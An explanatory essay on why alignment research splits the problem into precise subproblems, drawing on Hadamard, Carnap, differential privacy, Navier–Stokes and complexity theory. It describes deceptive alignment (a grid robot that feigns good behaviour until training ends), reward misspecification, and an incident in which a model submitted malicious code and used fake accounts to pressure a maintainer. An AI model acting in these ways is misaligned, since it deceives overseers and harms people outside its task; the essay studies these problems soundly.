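# Breaking AI alignment into precise subproblems, and the risk of leaving out the hard part

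## Why researchers break alignment into precise subproblems

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it intend. The problem has no agreed formal statement, and nobody knows how to solve it in general. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort on smaller parts of the problem, each precise enough to settle with a proof or a clean experiment. Mathematicians and engineers have long worked this way, but the smaller problems may leave out the difficult part of the original.

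In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, defined alignment by what a system tries to do. On this definition, a system that tries and fails is incompetent rather than misaligned. Filan asked how a misaligned AI would be worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair as far as it went, but it leaves out scale. If machines come to do nearly all the important thinking, there could be ten bad employees for every human being, and nobody else to give the work to.

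### A shop assistant on probation

Suppose a shopkeeper hires an assistant and wants her customers served honestly and well. The assistant is aligned if he is trying to serve them that way, even if he is slow at the till.

The shopkeeper cannot write down everything that "served well" involves, so she tracks customer ratings and corrects the assistant whenever they drop. Developers train AI models in roughly this way. They choose a *training objective*, a numerical score for the model's outputs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to improve the score. The objective can be a poor substitute for what the developers want, just as customers also give high ratings for flattery. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a score, so developers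 might reward the car for predicting what human drivers do. Most of that score comes from ordinary road, so a model that predicts slightly better there can outscore a much safer one, even if it gives hitting a rare hazard the same probability as steering round it.

Now suppose the assistant learned the job on quiet weekday mornings, among regulars who complain when something is wrong, and the shopkeeper then puts him on Saturdays, among tourists who never complain. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector that learned from photographs of cows on grass and fails on a cow standing on sand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more worrying version. An agent in a maze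 earns 1 point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score, so researchers can't tell from the score which one the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

A worse possibility is that the assistant wants what is in the safe and knows he will get the keys when his probation ends, so he serves everyone impeccably for three months. His record looks the same as an honest assistant's, and the better he understands how the shopkeeper judges him, the better it looks. The equivalent in AI is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves a different goal that it would pursue later.

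Hubinger and colleagues use a toy example to show the incentive to behave well during training. A robot on a three-by-three grid runs five episodes, two during training and three afterward. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. If it goes to B during training, the algorithm changes its goal, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in all three later ones.

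The example stipulates that the robot knows all this, and so it establishes an incentive and says nothing about how often real training produces such a model. Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions. The model's goal must extend beyond the next adjustment of its parameters. The model must have some picture of the objective that training selects for. And it must expect the threat of modification to end. They are careful to separate whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. (They also divide alignment into "outer" alignment, choosing a good objective, and "inner" alignment, getting the model to pursue it.)

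### Why the whole problem resists direct attack

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system is aligned, so they can't simply build one, test it, and try again if it fails. Even their definitions of alignment differ. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given. This is a standard for conduct, while Christiano's is a standard for motive. The assistant who is waiting for the keys meets AISI's standard for three months without ever meeting Christiano's.

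Even if researchers settled the definition, they could not measure alignment directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal state, and trials on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if they cannot. Judging what the substitutes imply is fuzzy. Other sciences can tolerate fuzzy judgements because later experiments correct them. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, and the mistake was not catastrophic. But an overconfident judgement that a dangerous AI is safe could lead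 to its deployment before anyone finds the error.

A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret the evidence even when the behaviour is blatant. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm followed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The behaviour could reflect misalignment or a mistaken belief about being in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence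 of misalignment either way. That seems right, but evaluators need such a recommendation because the field has no test for whether alignment has succeeded.

Without a way to measure misalignment, developers have to rely on arguments about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment through eight claims, including that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. It lists several limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evaluation organisation METR then reviewed the case externally. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could check the argument about the models but not the models themselves.

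Another obstacle is that the systems researchers worry about most do not exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common plan in which each generation of AI agents helps gather evidence that the next is safe. Each step infers that a stronger system is safe from evidence about weaker ones. That inference could fail if capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, a possibility Anthropic names as a limitation of its own case.

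Critics can always object that a partial solution is partial, and they will usually be right. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, turned this kind of rejection into a procedure. He proposes an algorithm, then rules it out if he can find any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

Christiano's first candidate is an AI that predicts what cameras will show after its actions and picks the plans whose predicted videos people rate highly. It fails because the AI could find a plan that tampers with the cameras. Next he gives the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed. That fails if the AI's knowledge of events off camera came from a search too large to break into pieces an assistant could handle. His third candidate restricts the AI to models of the world that people can understand, and his story of how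 it could fail involves an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. He then notices that this story is impossible, since a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer, but a less extreme version remains possible.

Christiano calls the statement of the problem "incredibly imprecise", because nobody has specified what counts as a plausible story or what an algorithm may assume about the world. So there is no clear standard for when a proposal or an objection succeeds. He still put the chance of finding a strategy that survives every story at 25 to 50 percent.

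### Special case, decomposition and formalisation

Researchers respond by working on a smaller or more precise subproblem. This can mean any of three operations, which go wrong in different ways.

Making a *special case* means adding an assumption that makes the problem easier. For example, a physicist might work out the path of a thrown object by assuming that there is no air. The answer may be wrong where the assumption doesn't hold, and ignoring air introduces little error for a cannonball but a large one for a feather. In alignment, one such assumption is the low-stakes setting, in which any small number of an AI's decisions matters little, so developers can train errors away in time. This excludes the single irreversible act, which is what many people fear most from a deceptively aligned system. Researchers could still learn a good deal about alignment from the low-stakes setting, and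 the omission is at least easy to see because the assumption is stated explicitly.

*Decomposition* divides the work into parts that somebody must later join, and the parts may not fit together even if each is done well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) splits alignment into specification (did we tell the system the right thing to do?) and generalisation (is it trying to do the right thing?), but acknowledges that the two often interact and amplify each other. For example, a shop assistant who has learned to chase ratings does little damage among regulars who would catch him out. The same flaw does more damage with tourists, and someone who studied the ratings and the change in customers separately could miss it.

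Bowkis and colleagues describe a related failure in safety assessments, where the overall verdict can be wrong even though every piece of evidence is right to within its stated uncertainty. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three tests fail together one time in a thousand. If the tests share a blind spot, for example because the model recognises all three as tests, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. An assessor who looks only at the individual error rates can't tell these cases apart.

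*Formalisation* replaces a vague question with an exact one. Christiano's example is early modern cryptography, where people worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. A formalisation can lose part of what the vague words meant. This loss is harder to spot than the loss from studying a special case, where the author has to state the simplifying assumption, such as that there is no air. An author who defines "learning a secret" may leave out a way of learning it that they never thought of.

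Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a current attempt to formalise alignment itself. They represent what people want by a large collection of requirements, each with three parts: a loss function ℓ that scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations in which to score them, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. A distribution T over requirements stands for the whole intention. The goal is a model h that minimises

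P [ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

This is the chance that the model fails a randomly chosen requirement. For the self-driving car, one requirement might cover driving on ordinary roads and another avoiding hazards. Once the car meets the first, driving even better on ordinary roads doesn't lower this chance and can't make up for hitting things.

Precise subproblems let researchers prove results. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing it takes to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training requirements and its performance on the whole population of requirements, where performance is measured by a penalty that grows as the square of each violation. To keep the error within ε with probability 1 − δ, their simplest method needs 8 log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and 1/ε examples of each, plus the same number of examples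 from the training requirements. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. The result holds for any model and any training method.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also acknowledge open problems, including how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people intend. A deceptively aligned model that can tell a test from real use could satisfy all 3,506 requirements and misbehave afterwards. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which covers only situations drawn from the distributions that the testers sample. The difficulty has moved into the choice of T and D, which is progress only if that choice is easier to get right than alignment was.

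People confuse these operations because a single piece of work can perform all of them. This framework formalises alignment, assumes that testers can draw requirements independently from the right population, and leaves the choice of that population as a separate task for others.

The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, supports this kind of work and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of AISI describes taking the argument that a system is safe, finding the assumptions it depends on, and turning them into precise theoretical statements or clean evaluations that many people can work on in parallel.

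The strategy, then, is to replace alignment with problems exact enough for people to agree on when they have solved one, and to build up from those solutions to the whole. The worry is that making a problem exact may also remove what made alignment hard, so that researchers solve many subproblems without reducing the original difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states that solving narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions does not establish general guarantees. That is true as a matter of logic, but it is also true of the thrown ball, and the physics of balls without air was still a large step towards the physics of balls with it. The objection therefore cannot count equally against every subproblem, and researchers have to ask of each one when solving it would advance the original problem.

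## What makes a problem well-posed, and what can change when it is made precise

In mathematics, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. This definition comes from Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician who studied the equations of physics in the early twentieth century. The third condition matters because no measurement is perfect.

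Hadamard's own example of an ill-posed problem uses Laplace's equation, ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0, which can describe the steady temperature u across a flat plate. Suppose an engineer measures the temperature along one edge (y = 0) and the rate at which it changes as one moves inward, then calculates the temperature inside. If both measurements are zero along the edge, the calculated temperature is zero everywhere. But if the measured rate is off by sin(nx)/n, the calculated temperature becomes sin(nx)·sinh(ny)/n². For n = 20, the measurement error never exceeds 0.05, yet the calculated temperature reaches about 600,000 one unit into the plate. A solution exists and is unique, but such a small measurement error makes it useless to the engineer.

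In a looser sense that is more useful for alignment, a problem is well-posed if its statement is precise enough for people to agree on whether a proposed solution works. "Find a number whose square is 4" fails Hadamard's test because 2 and −2 both work, but people can agree on whether a proposed answer is right by squaring it.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described something close to this looser standard in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). For Simon, a well-structured problem has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every permitted move, and all of this must take a feasible amount of computation. Even chess doesn't quite meet that last requirement. The rules determine who has won, but no player can search every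 continuation, so players judge which positions look strong instead.

One of Simon's main examples of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The architect starts from a client's vague wishes, calls to mind constraints such as cost and heating, and deals with them a few at a time. Each piece is fairly well structured while the architect works on it. Simon warned that a later decision can undo an earlier one whose reasons the architect has forgotten. Still, the client can look at the drawings and object that this isn't the house she wanted. Alignment researchers have no such client, so a mistake made while structuring the problem can go uncorrected much longer.

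### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied this structuring step in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and called it *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old everyday idea of a fish, roughly any animal that lives in water, with a narrower concept that excludes whales.

Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to stand in for it in most cases, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (support many general laws or theorems), and be as simple as the other criteria allow. He thought the similarity could be quite loose. Excluding whales from the concept of fish, for example, was worthwhile because zoologists could then state many more truths about all fish.

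Carnap also concluded that because the old concept is inexact, nobody can prove that the new one is correct, only judge it more or less satisfactory. This also applies to formal work on alignment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can prove how many requirements testers need to sample, but no theorem could show that failing few requirements is what people meant by "aligned".

In a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept. Strawson compared offering them a scientific substitute to giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that there is nothing wrong with making a sharper tool for a particular one. This is a fair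 point, but it does little to help someone who needed the original question answered.

W. V. Quine gave a more useful reply in *Word and Object* (1960), which was to identify the purposes the old concept served and require its replacement to serve only those. Strawson's objection then becomes a practical dispute about which purposes to include. For alignment, one purpose is surely to rule out an AI that behaves well only until it has the power to do harm, like a shop assistant who behaves impeccably until he gets the keys to the safe. A definition that counts such an AI as aligned has changed the subject in the way Strawson feared.

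Alan Turing's definition of computability is probably the most successful example of making an informal idea precise. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. If someone had found one, mathematicians could have recognised it as mechanical without a definition. But they needed a definition to prove that no such method exists, because the proof had to cover every possible method.

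Turing supplied one in 1936 by thinking about a clerk who calculates with a pencil on squared paper. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many states of mind, and can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Each step changes a little of what is on the paper and perhaps the clerk's state of mind. Turing described a simple machine with these same limits, argued that it could do anything the clerk could, and proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert and Ackermann's problem.

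Alonzo Church had already proposed a definition that picks out the same functions as Turing's, but Kurt Gödel found Church's case for it unconvincing and changed his mind only after Turing's analysis. Agreement between the definitions was not enough for Gödel, who wanted an argument that started from what a person following rules does. Most mathematicians took both the agreement and Turing's argument as evidence, along with the fact that nobody could produce a mechanical method that the definition missed. The definition did leave out running time, so a calculation that would outlast the universe still counts as computable. Computer scientists later built a separate theory of efficient computation to cover this.

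Definitions of alignment have not converged like this, as the difference between Christiano's and AISI's shows.

### Privacy without a promise of secrecy

Computer scientists had less success with privacy, because the original goal turned out to be impossible. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed as an ideal that access to a database such as a census should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it.

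Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this demand once readers may have outside knowledge. Suppose a reader already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that publishes average heights by nationality now gives away Gross's height, even if Gross isn't in it. The general proof works in a similar way. A useful database must tell readers something they couldn't have predicted, and that something can serve as the key to a coded secret. A reader who holds the coded secret learns it as soon as the database answers. (Cryptographers can meet a similar demand for secret messages, because an eavesdropper is supposed to learn nothing at all from those.)

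Gross's record makes no difference to the leak, and this suggests a different demand. Dwork and her colleagues Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith limited only the effect of one person's record. Let M be a procedure that takes a database and publishes an answer with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

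P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is zero, no person's record affects what M publishes, so the answers are useless. Larger values allow more accuracy but give less privacy.

Randomised response, a survey technique older than the definition, shows how this works. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 shop workers whether they have ever stolen from the till. Each worker privately spins a spinner, answers truthfully with probability 3/4, and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A worker who has stolen says yes with probability 3/4, and one who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

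If 200 of the workers have stolen, about 150 of them will say yes, and so will about 200 of the 800 honest ones. The researcher doubles the resulting 35 percent, subtracts 50 points, and recovers the true 20 percent. The estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points instead of about 1.3. An employer who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a particular worker was a thief should raise that to 43 percent after seeing the worker's yes. That is a real increase, but the worker can still plausibly blame the spinner.

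The new definition no longer covers some kinds of harm, as Dwork and Aaron Roth acknowledge in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). They give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premium. The study would have hurt him whether or not he took part, so differential privacy does not count this as a breach. The protection also weakens when people share a secret. If four members of a household each answer the same question about the household, four yeses can multiply the odds that the true answer is yes by 3⁴, or 81. No theorem determines how large ε can be before it becomes misleading to call the result "private".

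By Carnap's criteria this is a good replacement, because it is exact and very fruitful. For instance, the ε values of successive releases add up, so an organisation can limit the total, and the US Census Bureau used the definition to protect the 2020 census. It is less similar to what people ordinarily mean by privacy, but Dwork had proved that nobody could have privacy in that sense, which is a strong reason to replace it. Strawson's complaint would still apply to a company that told customers "your data is private" and let them assume the ordinary meaning.

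### The Navier–Stokes prize

Differential privacy came with a clear account of what it dropped. The Navier–Stokes prize problem is a case where the wording looked faithful for 26 years. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute attached $1 million to the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, which is a strong form of Hadamard's existence condition. The official statement, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), gives the equations for a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν as

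∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, div u = 0.

The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains friction, pressure and an outside force f, such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid is incompressible. The worry is *blowup*, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time.

Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements. A solver can prove that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, either in infinite space (A) or in a box that repeats in every direction (B). Alternatively, a solver can prove that solutions break down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, either in infinite space (C) or in the repeating box (D). The aim was to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

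This made both statements easier to prove, because a proof of smoothness doesn't have to handle a force and a proof of breakdown can use one. But it also means that A and C could both have been true, if solutions can blow up under some force but always stay smooth without one.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and it was formally checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on a limited region. The fluid's speed becomes unbounded at time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

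If the force could be anything, this would be trivial, because you could take any flow that blows up, calculate how far the equation is from balancing, and call the difference the force. The whole difficulty is keeping that difference smooth. OpenAI built a vortex whose core shrinks as the blowup approaches. With time τ remaining, its radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2) and its top speeds to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. In the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside, the imbalance itself grows without limit, so it can't serve as a smooth force. The proof adds rapid ripples there. Their average effect cancels the growing part, and further corrections leave a smooth remainder.

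Many specialists were unsatisfied. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Joseph Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considered the Clay problem settled but "the main problem" still open. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had helped develop the method of building a special force, confirmed that most other groups were working without one. Those groups wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up through its own internal forces. Martínez-Zoroa's collaborator Diego Córdoba defended the force, arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force.

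Mathematicians cannot get an unforced blowup from OpenAI's flow by switching off the force just before the blowup and taking the flow at that moment as a new starting point. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved this in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. They considered any flow that shares two features of OpenAI's, namely certain limits on how fast the flow grows when averaged around the axis, and exact rotational symmetry in the core. Such a flow cannot blow up at that point if the force is *real analytic* (its values in any small patch determine it everywhere else) and its values and first two derivatives stay bounded. A force of zero meets these conditions, and so does a uniform pull like gravity near the ground. Córdoba is right that outside forces act on real fluids, but gravity, the most familiar of them, couldn't do what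 OpenAI's force does.

The theorem does not cover constructions that lack either feature, so it is narrower than Howlett's report that it showed OpenAI's method could never extend to the full problem. It also left open whether unforced fluids blow up, which was answered two months later. On November 20, Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved blowup with no outside force, again with a Lean version. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

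Zero is a smooth force, so blowup without a force is also an example of blowup with a permitted one. But blowup with a force doesn't imply blowup without one, which is why the September theorem could satisfy the official wording and leave the experts' question open. It's unclear whether the earlier proof helped with the later one, since Tao describes the November strategy as one of the approaches mathematicians already expected to work. The Lean checks confirm only that a proof establishes its stated theorem, so they couldn't show whether it was the theorem people wanted.

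Even the unforced proof may fall short of the prize's purpose. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the institute's problems as a focus for deepening human understanding. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026), written just before OpenAI's announcement, calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for insight. In a post a few days earlier, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, and noted that a solution either way would not radically change weather or climate modelling.

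Some evidence supports this worry. Two weeks after the announcement, Geoff Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from OpenAI's solution. But understanding can also come later. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) completed a readable two-part account of the proof, for which they claim no original mathematics.

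No rewording of the problem could have guaranteed understanding, and the prize rules aren't meant to. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules (2022) require a solution to answer the problem as officially described, though the institute has sole discretion to decide whether a solution does so. In its September announcement, the institute called the problem "apparently" settled and its own evaluation "deliberately unhurried".

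The official statement also contained an ordinary mistake. For the repeating box, it originally did not explicitly require the pressure to repeat along with everything else. Without that condition, a fluid at rest could start moving with no force on it. For any smooth function a(t) that starts at zero, the whole fluid can move at velocity a(t) if the pressure is −a′(t)·x. The equations still balance, so the solution is no longer unique and Hadamard's second condition fails. An erratum adds the missing requirement, which was an easy fix because clearly nobody meant to allow a fluid that starts moving by itself. The problem with the outside force was harder to catch because Fefferman had allowed the force deliberately. The clearest evidence of how much it changed the problem came from studying a finished solution.

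## What "the hard part" means and how to tell whether a subproblem contains it

Specialists in fluid flow could say what the official Navier–Stokes problem left out because most of them agreed on the question they wanted answered. Alignment researchers often accuse one another of missing the hard part, meaning the difficulty that would remain if everything else were solved, but they disagree about what that difficulty is.

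### Soares's argument

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) made this accusation against most of the field. Its author, Nate Soares, then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that at some point a system will rapidly become competent in many areas its training never covered, and that whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over to the same extent. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

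His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so produced creatures with hunger and a sex drive. Then humans began to accumulate cultural knowledge much faster than their genes could change. They learned to do topology, which selection had never rewarded, and invented birth control. Their intelligence worked in the new setting, but their instincts no longer reliably led to more descendants.

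Soares explains the difference by the feedback a system gets from the world. An engineer with a false belief about steel will see her bridge fall down, but wanting the bridge for a bad purpose won't weaken the steel. A system that learns from reading, experiments or its own notes therefore gets constant feedback on how to achieve things and very little on what to achieve.

Soares concludes that most plans for alignment do not address the problem. He argues this through imagined dialogues with other researchers, and warns that he may be misrepresenting them. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that this would be useful, but sees no reason to expect truthfulness to survive the turn better than any other trained trait.

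Another plan trains a second system to report what the AI knows, so that developers can catch thoughts of deception early and train them away. Soares objects that if the AI's new abilities came from somewhere other than training, more training may not correct those thoughts quickly. The second system could also fail to read the AI's new concepts, just as brain-imaging tools developed on early mammals would fail to read abstract mathematics in a human brain. And if the second system becomes capable enough to keep up, developers have to keep it honest through its own turn.

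Soares thinks Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services tries to avoid the problem. He argues that either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains the whole difficulty. He is more positive about John Wentworth, who has himself accused the field of working on easy problems. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to find familiar concepts inside an alien mind. Soares doubts this, but thinks success would solve a big part of the problem.

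Soares doesn't object to simplifying a problem if the hard part remains. His example is building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody should want this AI, but the problem is simpler because "diamond" is much easier to define than "truth", and the builders wouldn't have to make the AI accept correction. Soares thinks the problem still contains the hard part, because nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, and so nobody knows how to build even this AI.

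The argument depends heavily on the claim that much of an AI's ability will come from outside its training. In one dialogue, Vivek Hebbar objects that every training step teaches a system something about both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so a good enough objective could improve both. In another, a composite of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah points out that natural selection never tried to align anyone, so a little deliberate effort might do much better. This seems a serious weakness in the analogy with natural selection, since developers can also inspect a system partway through training and retrain it.

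Soares replies that he has not heard of a specific method that would still work after the turn, and that his view does not predict much more warning than the field already has. He could be right, but then several years of well-behaved models would be little evidence against his view, and someone who rejects the evolutionary analogy has little other evidence for judging it.

### Rival accounts

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has long held that the hard part is tasks people can't evaluate. Developers correct an AI by judging its work, which fails when they can't tell good work from bad. Similarly, a shopkeeper who can't read accounts will reward her bookkeeper for accounts that look right, and she may end up with a skilled embezzler. This problem can arise even if an AI's abilities improve very slowly.

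Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write his post, says the bottleneck is instead that people don't understand what happens inside the networks they train. If the shopkeeper could read her assistant's mind, she could find out whether he wanted to rob the safe without first giving him the keys.

Bensinger was replying to Stuart Armstrong, who thinks the central problem is extending what people want to situations they have not considered. Armstrong argues that examples of safe and dangerous behaviour are easy to give, but that definitions that separate the examples cleanly fail when applied more generally. He and his colleagues built a small test of this using pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word. They then show the classifier a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It should detect that two different rules fit the labelled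 pictures and prompt people to say which one they meant. Soares replied that asking people is sensible but doesn't help anyone make a powerful system act on the answer.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on deceptive alignment and now works at Anthropic, judges current models to be fairly well aligned. But he argues that the field has not yet encountered the hard parts, which are overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and making sure models behave well for the right reasons. He worries most about training on long tasks, such as running a business, because it could select for models that seek power.

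Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026), he points to recent models' better results in automated audits for misbehaviour. He also thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, only a system good enough to take over alignment research. Their disagreement depends on whether the hard part comes before or after that handover. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that much alignment research is too fuzzy for experts to judge reliably, the hard part comes before the handover, because people would already be unable to evaluate the work they were handing over.

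Each account of the hard part gives a different reading of the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. Soares could say that the model's hacking skill carried over to a new situation but its restraint did not. The incident involves little of the hard part on Leike's account, because anyone could see that the conduct was bad. Bensinger could point out that investigators still couldn't tell to what extent the model believed its targets were simulated.

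Researchers' verdicts on a subproblem vary in the same way. The low-stakes setting assumes that developers have time to train errors away, which excludes a sudden turn that they can't reverse. Soares should therefore say that it misses the hard part, but someone who agrees with Leike should say that it keeps the hard part, because developers still have to recognise the errors. The diamond problem gets the opposite verdicts because it keeps the difficulty of directing a capable system, but people can check fairly easily whether something is diamond. The criticism that a subproblem misses the hard part is therefore incomplete until the critic says which account of the hard part they hold and why.

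### Reductions and completeness

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, defines exactly what it means for one problem to contain another's difficulty. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a way to turn any method for solving B into a method for solving A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. A problem is *complete* for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

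The standard example is satisfiability. The input is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters meets them all. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved results that make satisfiability complete for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore also solve a huge range of scheduling and routing problems. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow noted that OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 other open problems brought this one no closer to being solved.

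The special case where every condition has at most three entries is just as hard as the original, because longer conditions can be split. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or z" together with "not z or c or d", where z is a new letter. Both new conditions can be satisfied by making z false if a or b is true, or by making z true if c or d is true. If all four are false, the original condition fails, and so does the new pair, because its first condition holds only if z is true and its second only if z is false.

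If every condition has at most two entries, the problem becomes easy. The condition "a or b" means "if a is false, b is true", and a computer can quickly follow these implications and look for contradictions. A condition with three entries doesn't break down into pairs like this, so the fast method doesn't help with the original problem. A newcomer couldn't tell from the two restrictions alone that this one removes the difficulty and the other keeps all of it.

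Any method for the general problem also works on its special cases, so if a special case is provably hard, the general problem is too. But a solution to a special case solves the general problem only if someone also finds a reduction from the general problem to that special case, as there is for conditions of three entries.

### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the first half of this asymmetry. It models alignment as agreement between people and AI agents about how good various outcomes are. In the simplest version, a human and a robot face one task with D possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. They start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages, such as their current estimates of the value, and use each other's messages to rule out states. They agree once their estimates differ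 by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

The assumptions are generous. Both parties reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, and want to agree. The messages contain no noise, and each party knows which states the other can initially tell apart. Some earlier work assumed that both parties begin with the same prior probabilities, but Nayebi does not.

He proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

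D + 1/(ε²δ²).

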